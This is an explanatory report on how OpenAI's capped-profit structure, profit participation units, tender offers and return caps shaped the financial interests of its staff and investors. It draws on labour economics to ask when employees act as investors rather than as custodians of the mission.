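# Employee equity and investor interests in decisions at capped-profit AI companies

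## What staff and investors own in a capped-profit company

A capped-profit company limits how much money each investor and employee can take out of it and gives any excess to a nonprofit. OpenAI devised the form in 2019 and kept it until October 2025, when a recapitalization turned the capped claims into ordinary shares. During those years, OpenAI's staff held a financial stake in the company alongside its investors and worked for an organisation whose founding documents put its mission ahead of profit. The mission is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

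An employee with a stake in the company might think like an investor, who gains when the company's value rises, or like a custodian of the mission, who may sometimes want the company to earn less. The difference could matter when a model is profitable but risky to release, or when staff and the board are in conflict. Much depends on the terms of the stake, which was more unusual than an ordinary share.

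### Why OpenAI took on investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. Its founding donors pledged $1 billion, but tax records show that only a fraction of it arrived (Kahn, *The inside story of ChatGPT*, 2023). Training large neural networks cost tens of millions of dollars, and so did the combined pay of good researchers. Ilya Sutskever, the lead scientist, earned $1.9 million a year in the lab's first years. Elon Musk, one of the founding donors, left the board in February 2018 and that December told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to OpenAI's timeline of its dispute with Musk.

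In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. It said it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and people, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the new arm could earn a limited return, and employees could get "startup-like equity", a stake that gains value as the company does. Staff ownership was one reason for the structure from the start. OpenAI then had about 100 employees, and most of them moved to the new arm.

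The "LP" stands for limited partnership, a business with two classes of partner. A general partner runs it. Limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits, but do not manage. At OpenAI, the investors and employees were both limited partners. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a small company whose only member was the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's board controlled the whole enterprise. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) also describes a subsidiary one level below the partnership. Microsoft held a minority stake in that subsidiary, and OpenAI GP LLC managed it too.

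OpenAI allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a financial interest in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without such an interest could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees. In March 2019, the board had three employees (Sutskever, chief executive Sam Altman and chief technology officer Greg Brockman) and five outsiders, including Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors.

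Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came before their returns, even if that cost them their entire stake. The operating agreement for the Microsoft subsidiary, which Aprill and colleagues quote, contained a blunter warning that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Limited partners therefore had a capped payout with no guaranteed minimum, and they had agreed in advance that the board could spend all the profit on research.

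### The caps

OpenAI limited returns with a cap multiple, the most a holder can receive for each dollar invested or granted. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after that investment had returned $1 billion. Anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's cap of 100 times the original investment applied only to first-round investors, though people often apply it to the whole company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, for example, describes the old structure as one in which any profit above 100 times an investor's original holding went back to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each limited partner in advance, and it expected the multiples to fall in later rounds as the company made progress and new investors took less risk. Microsoft,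 which invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) noted that later investors would have different caps.

In 2021 Altman said that the cap had fallen to a single-digit multiple of the investment, apparently meaning the cap for new investors. Microsoft's terms, which reporters obtained in 2023, are consistent with his remark. They allowed a profit of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, about seven times the stake, or about eight times counting the return of the stake itself.

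Press reports in 2023 described a further change, under which the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. If the increase compounds, a limit of $1 billion becomes about $2.5 billion after five years. A holding below the cap would never reach it if the holding grew more slowly than 20 percent a year. OpenAI did not announce this term, and the recapitalization superseded it before it had been in effect for a full year.

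### The order of payment

A cap settles how much each party can receive. It does not settle who gets paid first, and in a company that was losing money this mattered a good deal. The fullest account comes from documents that Kahn saw in January 2023, when Microsoft was committing up to $10 billion more. They set out this sequence:

1. The first investors recover the capital they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75 percent of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
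3. Microsoft's share drops to 49 percent, until it has made a profit of $92 billion. Over the same period the other venture investors and OpenAI's employees take another 49 percent between them, until they have received about $150 billion.
4. Once these limits are reached, the stakes revert to the nonprofit.

The remaining 2 percent in the third step was the nonprofit's, according to a report by the news site Semafor that Fortune (2023) relayed.

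Some arithmetic shows how far off the last step was. Microsoft recovers $13 billion at 75 percent once OpenAI has paid out about $17 billion in profits. It then needs another $188 billion of profits to earn $92 billion at 49 percent. By that point the other investors and the staff have also received $92 billion, and they need a further $118 billion of profits to reach $150 billion. The nonprofit would own everything only after OpenAI had distributed something like $320 billion, of which about a fifth would have gone to the nonprofit along the way. (This leaves aside the first investors' capital, and it assumes that Microsoft's share passes to the nonprofit as soon as Microsoft reaches its limit.)

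OpenAI's projected revenue for 2022 was just under $30 million, and its projected loss was $544.5 million. *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up* (Kahn, 2023) assumes that OpenAI would make a $350 million profit in 2024 and double it every year after that. Even under these assumptions, which Kahn thought hugely optimistic, Microsoft would wait about a decade to receive all the money due to it.

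Other estimates of the capped claims are similar. Microsoft's $105 billion (its stake plus its profit) and the $150 billion for everyone else total $255 billion. The columnist Matt Levine estimated about $272 billion, which thezvi cites in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

According to Kahn, staff were in the same pool as the venture investors, drew on the same 49 percent and shared the same collective limit, so their interests as holders were close to those of the investors. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* describes a different order of payment, in which the earliest investors and employees are paid first, up to 100 times, and Microsoft is paid afterwards. Kahn's version deserves more weight because Kahn worked from the deal documents, while Sacra, a research vendor, used secondary sources. Both could still be partly right if the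 earliest staff had better terms than later staff.

OpenAI has said publicly that it capped first-round returns at 100 times the investment, that it expected lower multiples in later rounds, that it negotiated each cap, and that the nonprofit had a right to the excess. It did not publish the percentages or dollar limits, which are known only from news reports. In a news report carried by Newsio, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the outline of Microsoft's deal, under which Microsoft would get its investment back and then a percentage of profits up to an agreed cap, with the rest going to the nonprofit.

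### What a profit participation unit was

OpenAI staff received their stake as profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on a portion of the company's future profits. An ordinary share is a piece of the company itself and can make its owner rich even if the company has never made a profit. Raines, in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, gives the example of Uber, which listed on the stock market without ever having turned a profit. A PPU would have paid nothing if OpenAI had never turned a profit, but its holder could still have made money by selling it to somebody who expected profits to come. In practice, staff got paid through such sales.

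Unlike stock options, PPUs cost staff nothing. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so the employee has to pay to use it and gains only if the share price has risen in the meantime. Restricted stock units, the promises of future shares that large technology companies give their employees, also cost staff nothing. Newspapers often wrote about OpenAI "shares" and "stock" before the October 2025 recapitalization, but those words referred to PPUs, which were claims on profit.

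The units were held in a holding company formerly called OpenAI Holdings and later called Aestas, the name used in an exit letter from OpenAI to departing staff. The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), which took effect that April, opens by warning that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to do so. The company could reinvest all of its cash flow in research without owing its members anything. Its manager was OpenAI GP LLC, the same nonprofit-controlled company that ran the partnership, so holding units gave employees no formal part in running OpenAI.

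Employees earned their units through vesting, the schedule by which granted equity becomes the employee's own. Under the Aestas agreement, nothing vested until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant did. The rest vested in equal monthly portions over the next three years. If OpenAI valued a grant at $2 million, an employee who left after eleven months would have kept none of it. One who stayed a full year would have owned $500,000 worth, and about $42,000 more each month after that. The company could agree to different terms with individuals.

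In December 2025, after its recapitalization, OpenAI abolished the waiting period before new employees' equity starts to vest. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, attributes the change to competition for scarce engineers. Built In reports that the wait had been six months, which would make sense if OpenAI had already shortened it from a year.

Vested PPUs were still hard to turn into cash. Members needed the company's consent to transfer them, while owners of listed shares can sell on any trading day without permission. People who left had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days or lose even their vested units, and after leaving they kept only the economic rights. They could not inspect the company's books, but once a year they could pay an outside accountant to check that they had received what they were owed. OpenAI could also buy them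 out at fair market value at any time.

### Did staff units have their own cap?

OpenAI capped employees' returns, though the size of the cap is uncertain. OpenAI's 2019 announcement states that employees' returns were limited, as investors' were, and that the company negotiated the limit partner by partner, but it gives no figure for staff. A description of OpenAI's job offers that circulated online in 2023 put the limit at 10 times the original value of the grant, so a $2 million grant could never bring in more than $20 million. Sacra's figure for the earliest employees is 100 times. Kahn's documents contain only the collective limit of about $150 billion that staff shared with the venture investors.

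These accounts can all be true if the multiple depended on when a person joined. Someone who joined in 2019 took much more risk than someone who joined after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI had announced that investors' multiples would depend on when they invested.

However, the sale prices do not fit a strict cap on each grant. The compensation site Levels.fyi, which Raines quotes, reported that all PPUs had the same value and that OpenAI priced new grants at the price investors had last paid for staff units. Under a strict cap, old units should have sold for less than new ones. A unit worth $10 at grant could never have paid out more than $100 under a tenfold cap, so no informed buyer would have paid $210 for it, the price in the late 2024 sale. Either the cap reset when a unit changed hands, or buyers did not expect it to limit their payout. Most likely, staff units did have a cap, which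 was 10 times for people joining around 2023, and it had little visible effect on the price staff could sell for.

### Tender offers

For most of Silicon Valley's history, start-up employees could not sell their equity until the company went public. Companies now stay private for longer, and many arrange tender offers, in which staff may sell some of their equity to outside investors at a set price. Under the Aestas agreement, the manager decided when a tender took place, at what price, how many units staff could sell, and who could buy or sell.

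OpenAI has held several. In the one that closed in early 2023, investors bought what The Information described as employee profit units, at a price that implied a value of roughly $27 billion for the company. By that autumn another sale was in preparation, at a valuation that Aprill and colleagues give as $80 billion to $90 billion. It was still pending when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and it eventually valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sums then grew quickly:

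| Sale | Company valuation | Amount sold | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | about $27 billion | undisclosed | outside investors |
| 2023–24 | $86 billion | undisclosed | outside investors |
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | up to $1.6 billion | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | about $7 billion | OpenAI itself |

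The value of a single unit rose more slowly than OpenAI's valuation, because the company kept issuing new equity and each existing unit came to represent a smaller part of it. Even so, according to a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, equity rose more than a hundredfold for people who were at OpenAI when it first issued equity to staff.

About 400 current and former employees could sell equity to SoftBank in late 2024, an average of about $4 million each if they sold the full amount. Fortune (2024) reported that sellers had to have received their equity more than two years earlier. The same rule applied in 2025, so many employees who joined after ChatGPT launched could first sell in that October's sale. Between the two tenders, SoftBank bought $1 billion of employee holdings in a separate deal at a $300 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2025).

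The October 2025 sale was by far the largest up to then, with more than 600 people taking part. OpenAI had previously limited each person to $10 million, which frustrated senior researchers who held far more. It raised the limit to $30 million, citing demand from investors. About 75 people, an eighth of the sellers, sold the full $30 million. Together they sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, while the other sellers averaged around $8 million each. Some of those who reached the limit put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that commit money to charity. The buyers also included Dragoneer, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and T. Rowe Price, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*.

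By August 2026 staff owned ordinary shares, and that month OpenAI itself bought shares from them. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company paid roughly $7 billion at the valuation of its latest funding round. Because OpenAI was the buyer, the money came out of funds it could have spent on something else.

Tenders also linked staff pay to fundraising. Sacra's *Fundraising Fuels OpenAI Employee Upside* points out that PPUs rose in value whenever new investors bought in at a higher valuation. An employee with unsold units could therefore gain from a successful funding round long before OpenAI had any profit to share.

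### How much of staff pay is equity

OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based pay in 2025, Fore reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). That is roughly $6 billion, or 46.2 percent of the company's revenue. The nearest precedent among large technology start-ups is Google, whose average around the time of its listing was about a sixth as high after adjusting for inflation. Salaries at OpenAI start above $200,000 for many roles and exceed $500,000 for some technical ones, so a typical employee's equity for the year was worth several times their salary.

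Individual holdings can differ widely from an average like this. Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that he held equity worth about $30 billion. Altman has said he owns none, and his salary in 2024 was $76,001.

Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models, never capped profits. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Its investors and staff own equity with no limit on what it can pay, so there are no excess profits to pass to a nonprofit, although a trust whose members hold no Anthropic stock elects some of the directors. Anthropic's staff have also been able to sell some of their equity. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the combined amount cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic employees at $14 billion. Fore notes that Anthropic's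 seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but this is a personal promise, and the company's legal form doesn't limit what they or any other employee may keep.

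## What it means for an employee to act as an investor

OpenAI's staff clearly had a financial interest in the company's value, but this doesn't tell us whether they did anything differently because of it.

### Interest, motive and belief

An employee can have a financial interest, be motivated by it, and hold beliefs that it has shaped. People often confuse these three different things.

Suppose an employee has a $4 million stake in a company, and releasing a model would raise the company's value by 10 percent, adding $400,000 to her stake. She thinks the release would do some harm to the mission, and she would give up $250,000 to prevent that harm. She supports the release because she stands to gain more than that, but without the stake she would have opposed it.

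A colleague with the same stake at first thinks the harm is worse, and would give up $500,000 to prevent it. Over the next few weeks, he finds the reassuring arguments more convincing than he would have without a stake. He comes to think preventing the harm is worth only $200,000 and supports the release with a clear conscience. Another colleague decided years before she joined that quick releases help the mission, and she would support this one even if she had no stake. All these people have the same interest and take the same position, so an outsider would have trouble telling them apart.

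In this report, an employee acts as an investor when they choose what raises the value of their equity over what serves the company's mission. They might threaten to resign, make an argument to the board, or stay silent, as when someone with unsold options decides not to report a safety problem.

Applying the definition requires someone to judge what the mission favors in a given decision. OpenAI's mission is broad enough for sincere employees to disagree about whether almost any release serves it. An employee's motives should be judged by their own interpretation of the mission, preferably one they gave before any money depended on it. The board's interpretation matters more for judging whether staff are moving the company away from its mission, because the board is responsible for the mission.

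An employee's actions alone seldom reveal their motives. An employee who only wants to get rich will favour fast releases, big funding rounds and a high valuation. So will one who believes that AGI will be safe only if a careful company builds it first, and that being first takes billions of dollars and the best researchers.

Altman, who said he owned no equity in OpenAI, comes close to being a real example of someone who wants what investors want without having a stake. *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) reports that investors were pressing him to take one because they like founders to have "skin in the game". According to an unnamed source, he replied that anyone who didn't understand the intrinsic motivation of getting to helpful AGI faster shouldn't be investing. If the source is right, Altman wanted the same speed as investors and gave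 the mission as his reason.

### Who takes the job

People choose their employers, so a company's staff differ from outsiders before they own any equity. Economists call this selection. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2004) models how selection interacts with pay when some workers care about what their organisation does.

In this model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort level, *e*, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2, so each equal increase costs more than the one before. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage *w* plus a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer. A worker who shares the mission values success at θ, on top of any pay.

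The worker's expected payoff is *e*(*b* + θ) + *w* − *e*²/2, which is highest when *e* = *b* + θ. The bonus, *b*, and the worker's belief in the mission, θ, therefore raise effort equally, and a worker with more of one needs less of the other to work just as hard. The employer knows this and picks the bonus that maximises its own payoff, (π − *b*)(*b* + θ) − *w*. A bigger bonus increases effort but leaves the employer a smaller share of the gain. The best choice is *b* = (π − θ)/2, or no bonus if the worker values success more than the employer does.

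This changes when the worker has a good offer elsewhere. At the effort the worker will choose, the job is worth (*b* + θ)²/2 + *w* to the worker. If the other offer is worth *u*, the employer has to raise the bonus until the two are equal, which gives *b* = √(2(*u* − *w*)) − θ. The table shows the results when success is worth 0.4 to the employer and the outside offer is worth 0.125 more than the fixed wage.

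| How much the worker values success (θ) | Bonus without an outside offer | Effort | Bonus with the outside offer | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5, more than the employer can afford | no hire |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The worker in the middle row cares equally about the mission in both situations, but the bonus triples once another employer is interested. OpenAI's large equity grants could therefore mean either that its staff care mostly about money or that they care about the mission and have high-paying offers elsewhere. Knowing how much less than a rival's offer an employee will accept would be more informative than knowing the size of the grant, since in the model a motivated worker's bonus is lower by exactly θ.

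Besley and Ghatak cite research finding that for-profit hospitals in the United States rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals do. The nonprofits tied top managers' pay more closely to economic results as managed care spread and competition increased.

In the model, workers and employers also sort themselves by mission, so people who care about a cause end up working for organisations that share it. This probably describes OpenAI's early recruits fairly well. It is a less safe assumption for later recruits, because employers in the model can see who is motivated, while a real employer offering millions of dollars will get applications from people who have only learned to talk about the mission.

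Besley and Ghatak (2017), in *Profit with purpose?*, propose that companies balancing profit against a social benefit nobody can measure should select managers for their pro-social motivation. This method is only as reliable as the employer's ability to recognise that motivation.

Motivated staff can also hold a company to its mission. When the outside offer is too weak to matter and the employer pays a bonus, the employer's payoff in the 2004 model is (π + θ)²/4 − *w*, so the employer gains from a change only if π + θ rises. A commercial turn that raised π from 0.4 to 0.5 but cut the worker's θ from 0.2 to 0.05 would leave the employer worse off. Besley and Ghatak use the term "mission drift" for an employer diverting the mission after hiring people who believed in it, and they see this danger as a reason to have a board of trustees.

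Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) write in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that staff values might lead AI companies to do more safety research than corporate incentives would, but that the companies may become more profit-driven as the financial stakes grow. They left values out of their analysis, partly because they couldn't tell how those values would translate into research priorities.

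The model has limited application to equity because its bonus rewards the same success that the mission-minded worker wants. The worker's financial interest therefore never conflicts with the mission. Equity can create that conflict, since a company's value may rise when it sets its mission aside.

### Paying people to work against their beliefs

Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, tested the theory with an experiment that did include such a conflict. During the 2012 US presidential election, they surveyed students about their politics and some weeks later randomly assigned them to work for Barack Obama's campaign or Mitt Romney's. The students stuffed and addressed real campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio. Some received only a base wage, and others got an extra $0.50 or $1.00 per letter.

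Students working for the candidate they preferred produced 72 percent more than students working for the other candidate. Most of the gap came from students holding back when they disliked the cause. Compared with students who had no strong preference, mismatched students produced 43 percent less, while matched students produced only about a quarter more.

Paying per letter raised output by 13 percent among matched students and by 86 percent among mismatched students, recovering more than two-thirds of the output lost to the mismatch. The mismatched students resemble an employee choosing between equity and mission, since they earned money by helping a cause they opposed, and for many of them a dollar a letter was enough incentive. However, stuffing envelopes for a rival candidate is a small betrayal, and one batch of letters would not have decided the election. People might demand more money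 when they think the harm is serious, though OpenAI's staff also stood to gain far more than a dollar a letter.

### Why companies give equity to ordinary staff

The obvious reason to give employees equity is to make them work harder for shareholders. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) tested whether this could explain why American companies were granting options around 1999. They used a government survey of 1,437 workplaces, the financial filings of 798 listed companies, and 247 detailed responses to a National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO) survey of companies with broad option plans.

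One study of employee stock options assumed that companies had chosen the size of their grants sensibly, and asked what would have to be true of employees for the grants to pay off as incentives. At one company with fewer than 50 staff, a middle manager's options covered 0.015 percent of the firm. The manager would want about $4,600 a year as compensation for the risk of owning them. For the grant to be worthwhile, it had to induce the manager to produce an extra $10,200 a year through effort that cost the manager $2.60.

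For incentives to explain the grants at a company with more than 10,000 staff, the extra output had to be worth $63,500 a year and the effort behind it had to cost about two cents. If such cheap improvements were available, the company could surely find a simpler way to reward them. Oyer and Schaefer therefore rejected incentives as the explanation for broad grants, and two other explanations fitted better.

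One reason companies grant stock options is to retain employees. Employees who leave lose their unvested options, which tend to be worth most when the industry is booming and rivals are hiring. If market salaries for middle managers swing by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years, a company may find it cheaper to grant options than to keep adjusting pay.

The other explanation was that options attract optimists. An employee who expects the share price to rise quickly values options at more than they cost the company to grant. Oyer and Schaefer calculated that at 205 of 216 companies, a moderately risk-averse employee who expected growth of 25 percent a year would prefer the actual package to an all-cash one that cost the company the same. Broad plans were also more common at companies that were small, had volatile share prices, or were losing cash.

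This kind of selection works on beliefs about the company's future, which makes it harder to tell whether equity shaped those beliefs. OpenAI's valuation more than tripled in the year to October 2025, so its equity would have appealed strongly to anyone who expected that growth. A person who thought OpenAI was likely to build AGI first had reason to value its equity highly and may well have thought its leadership good for the world. If staff with a lot of equity are unusually confident in the company, that confidence may be why they accepted the equity.

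### Whether equity changes how staff work

Later studies support the incentive explanation more than Oyer and Schaefer's calculations do. In *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, Hochberg and Lindsey (2010) used a statistical method designed to separate cause from correlation, and found that companies whose staff options carried stronger incentives later performed better. The effect was concentrated in companies that had fewer employees, had good growth prospects, and gave options to staff in general. Hochberg and Lindsey suggest that co-workers who all hold options cooperate more and monitor each other. This might compensate for the weak individual incentive that Oyer and Schaefer calculated.

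Kim and Ouimet (2014) found in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* that employee share ownership plans covering less than 5 percent of the shares benefited both workers and shareholders at companies of moderate size. The effect was weaker at companies with too many employees, because each could leave the effort to others. Larger plans had little effect on average, and companies often adopted them for reasons other than incentives.

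Not all research finds that employee equity improves company performance. The business magazine strategy+business describes research in which options improved performance when executives held them but did little when other staff did. *Sharing Ownership via Employee Stock Ownership*, a review of more than 50 large studies from 25 years, concludes that employee ownership is associated with better results on average but doesn't automatically produce them. NCEO cites a pooled analysis that found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and company performance, so ownership accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in performance between companies.

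Employee ownership probably improves performance slightly on average, and more in small groups where people can see what the others are doing. But these studies measured performance, which employees can improve without giving up anything they believe in. Someone who works late because they own shares hasn't chosen the shares over the mission. The research gives some reason to think that equity can influence staff, particularly in close-knit groups, but it provides little evidence about what they do when their financial interests conflict with the mission.

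### Sincere beliefs that follow the money

Motivated reasoning is the habit of accepting a welcome conclusion on weaker evidence than one would demand for an unwelcome one. In selection, people who already believe in the company take its equity, whereas in motivated reasoning their belief grows after they receive it.

AI companies leave plenty of room for motivated reasoning. Nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be or whether a less careful rival would release something similar within months, so an employee who wants to approve a release can usually find a respectable argument for it. The employee needn't be lying, and asking about motives won't help much, because the employee will sincerely cite the mission. The belief can also last longer than the financial stake. Someone who has spent three years defending fast releases to friends and colleagues may keep defending them long after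 selling their last unit of equity.

### Four tests

Since neither conduct nor sincerity is enough to identify an investor's motive, the useful evidence is about what changes when the money changes. Four questions help:

1. Do interest and mission diverge in this case?
2. Does conduct vary with the size of the stake?
3. Does it change after the employee sells the stake or gives it away?
4. Does it change when another employer offers the same pay?

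Most of an employee's work doesn't show whether they are acting as an investor. Fixing a bug, for example, both raises the company's value and serves its mission. Decisions where those two goals conflict are more informative but rarer, such as whether to shelve a profitable model or share safety research with a competitor.

Comparing people with large and small stakes is difficult because they also differ in other ways. Large holders at OpenAI tended to have joined early, many were senior, and some had kept their units because they were optimistic. A fairer comparison would take two people hired for the same job a few months apart, one before and one after a jump in the price of new units. The earlier recruit would get more units for a grant of the same dollar value, for reasons unrelated to character.

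It is hard to tell whether selling shares changes what employees say, because someone may sell after losing faith in the company, and the lost faith would then explain the change. OpenAI's two-year holding rule helps separate the two effects. In October 2025, an employee just past the two-year mark could sell, while a colleague hired slightly later could not. If the two began to talk differently about risky releases, the sale would be a good explanation. Many of the largest holders still had a financial stake in the company after selling, because they could sell only part of what they held.

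An equal offer from another company shows whether an employee stays for the pay. To be equal, the offer has to replace unsold and unvested equity as well as salary. In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers who share their employer's mission would stay even for somewhat less pay, while workers who care only about pay have no preference between equal offers. Friends, status and immigration papers also keep people where they are. OpenAI's staff faced a rough version of this choice in November 2023, when most of them signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft.

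### Three imagined employees

Suppose an employee received a $2 million grant with a tenfold cap, and her units have reached their $20 million limit. She argues for a release that could double the company's value. Since she wouldn't receive any of the increase, a wish for more money is a poor explanation of why she supports the release. Few real caps seem to have worked this strictly, however.

An employee whose equity has reached its $20 million cap can still lose money if the company's value falls too far to pay her the full amount. Her financial interest is therefore most likely to diverge from the mission when the board wants to do something costly, such as withdrawing a successful product. If she fights the withdrawal as hard as colleagues with the same amount to lose, then drops her objections after selling her units, money was probably her motive. A job offer from another company would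 match her current position only if it secured the $20 million she already has. Leaving for a job with new, uncapped equity would be evidence that she wanted more money, but she would be leaving for better pay rather than equal pay.

Another employee has pledged all of his equity, worth $10 million, to a charity that fights malaria. If the company's value doubles, the charity gets $20 million, and he may care about that more than most people care about a bigger house. He could support a risky release to increase the donation. By the definition used here, he would then be acting as an investor, even though his motive is generous. The release would be as risky for everyone else as if he wanted the money for himself.

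An employee who pledges his equity to charity is still exposed to its value, because he owns the units and can change his mind. Some exposure remains even after he hands them over, if the charity keeps them. If he becomes less enthusiastic about high valuations once the charity sells, the equity had been influencing him. A rival's offer of equal pay would do as much for the charity as his current job does, so he would need some other reason to stay. Anthropic's co-founders, who have pledged 80 percent of their wealth, are in a milder version of this position.

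The hardest employee to assess is one who thinks that only the leading company can make AI safe. He believes that whatever strengthens his employer helps the mission, so his financial interest and the mission hardly ever conflict, and observers can't tell from his everyday conduct which one motivates him. It would help to know whether he held this view before he had any equity, and whether colleagues with the same view and smaller stakes push as hard as he does. If he still holds it after selling all his equity, that counts in his favour, but less than it seems to, because a belief he formed because of the equity can persist after he sells it.

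A better test would come if a rival with a stronger safety record pulled clearly ahead and offered him the same pay. His own theory would then favour the rival, but any equity he kept in his company would give him a reason to want it to catch up. He might take the job, or press his company to share its safety research with the rival. Or he might find reasons to dismiss the rival's lead. Pride in years of work could also lead him to dismiss it, so his equity would be the likelier explanation only if colleagues who had already sold theirs were more willing to help the rival.

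## How a profit cap changes what equity holders want

OpenAI said it capped returns to ensure that most of the value it created would benefit everyone, and to get investors and employees to balance "commerciality with safety and sustainability" (OpenAI's website, quoted in Weiss 2026, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*).

Weiss reconstructs the reasoning behind the second aim. Most people will give up a limited amount of money to protect society, so the less they stand to gain from a harmful decision, the more often they will oppose it. For example, an employee might be willing to give up $250,000 to prevent a harmful release, but not $400,000. She would not oppose the release if it added $400,000 to her stake, but she would if a cap limited her gain to $100,000.

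A profit cap works as intended for an equity holder whose stake is already close to its limit, because further profit can add little to its value. For other holders, the cap may have no effect, or it may make them cautious about the wrong things.

### The payout formula

Suppose someone receives a share *s* of a company when the company is worth *V*₀, with a cap multiple of *m*. The stake is worth *sV*₀ at the start, so the holder can never receive more than *m* times that amount. If the company ends up worth *V*, and the holder's share has stayed the same, then

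payout = *s* × min(*V*, *mV*₀)

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. While the company is worth less than *mV*₀, each extra dollar of value brings the holder *s* dollars, just as an ordinary share would. Above *mV*₀, extra value brings the holder nothing. The cap binds at that point. (The formula treats the company as paying out its whole value on one final day, and it leaves out the order in which OpenAI had agreed to pay people.)

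The point at which the cap binds varied greatly among OpenAI's holders. In *OpenAI governance by force*, Asplund puts the company's value at $1 billion when the earliest investors bought in. Those who bought in 2021 had made 4.3 times their money on paper by the time of the share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which implies that they bought at a valuation of $20 billion.

| Holder | Company value at entry | Cap multiple | Cap binds at |
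|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investors | $1 billion | 100 | $100 billion |
| Investors who bought in 2021 | $20 billion | 9 | $180 billion |
| Staff with units priced at the early 2023 sale | $27 billion | 10 | $270 billion |
| Staff with units priced at the 2023–24 sale | $86 billion | 10 | $860 billion |
| Staff with units priced at the late 2024 sale | $157 billion | 10 | $1,570 billion |

Only the first multiple comes from an OpenAI announcement. The second is the highest that fits Altman's remark about single digits, and the staff figures use the tenfold limit that circulated online in 2023.

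OpenAI was worth $500 billion when it replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares in October 2025. On these figures, the holders in the first three rows had nothing more to gain by then. An employee whose units dated from the $86 billion sale could still gain a good deal, and would have been just short of the cap even at the $852 billion valuation that Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives for 2026. Most of OpenAI's staff joined late, at high valuations, so a fixed multiple limits them least.

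Dilution shrinks each holder's share as the company issues new equity. The holder's dollar limit stays the same, so the company must be worth more before the cap binds. If the holder keeps a fraction *d* of the original share, the cap binds at *mV*₀/*d*. A first-round investor whose share had halved would reach the limit when OpenAI was worth $200 billion.

Asplund does not account for dilution. The investment firm Khosla Ventures put in $50 million, which would buy 5 percent of a company worth $1 billion. Asplund values the stake at $4.3 billion, which is still 5 percent of $86 billion. OpenAI issued a lot of new equity in between, so the valuations at which investors would reach their caps were probably well above those in the table.

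### A safe plan and a gamble

Suppose a company's equity holders got their equity when it was worth $50 billion, and their returns are capped at 10 times that value, so the cap binds when the company is worth $500 billion. The company has to choose between a safe plan that leaves it worth $400 billion and a gamble that leaves it worth either $1,200 billion or nothing, with equal chances.

The table shows each party's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, if it holds all the claims of its type. An employee with 0.01 percent of the company would expect one ten-thousandth of the holders' figures.

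| | Safe plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Holder with no cap | 400 | 600 |
| Holder with a cap of 10 | 400 | 250 |
| Holder with a cap of 100 | 400 | 600 |
| Nonprofit, if all the holders have a cap of 10 | 0 | 350 |

Without a cap, the holder prefers the gamble. A cap of 10 reverses this preference, because the holder receives only $500 billion if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails. A cap of 100 binds only at $5,000 billion, so it has no effect and the holder again prefers the gamble.

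The holder's preference switches at a cap multiple of 16, where a successful gamble pays $800 billion and half of that equals what the safe plan pays. According to Weiss, Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was rumoured to have a cap of 20, which in this example would be too high to make the holder choose the safe plan.

A holder with no cap wants the gamble whenever its chance of success is above one in three, whereas a holder with a cap of 10 wants it only if the chance is above four in five. A low cap would therefore lead holders to reject the wide range of gambles between those two figures, which is the best financial argument for caps as a restraint.

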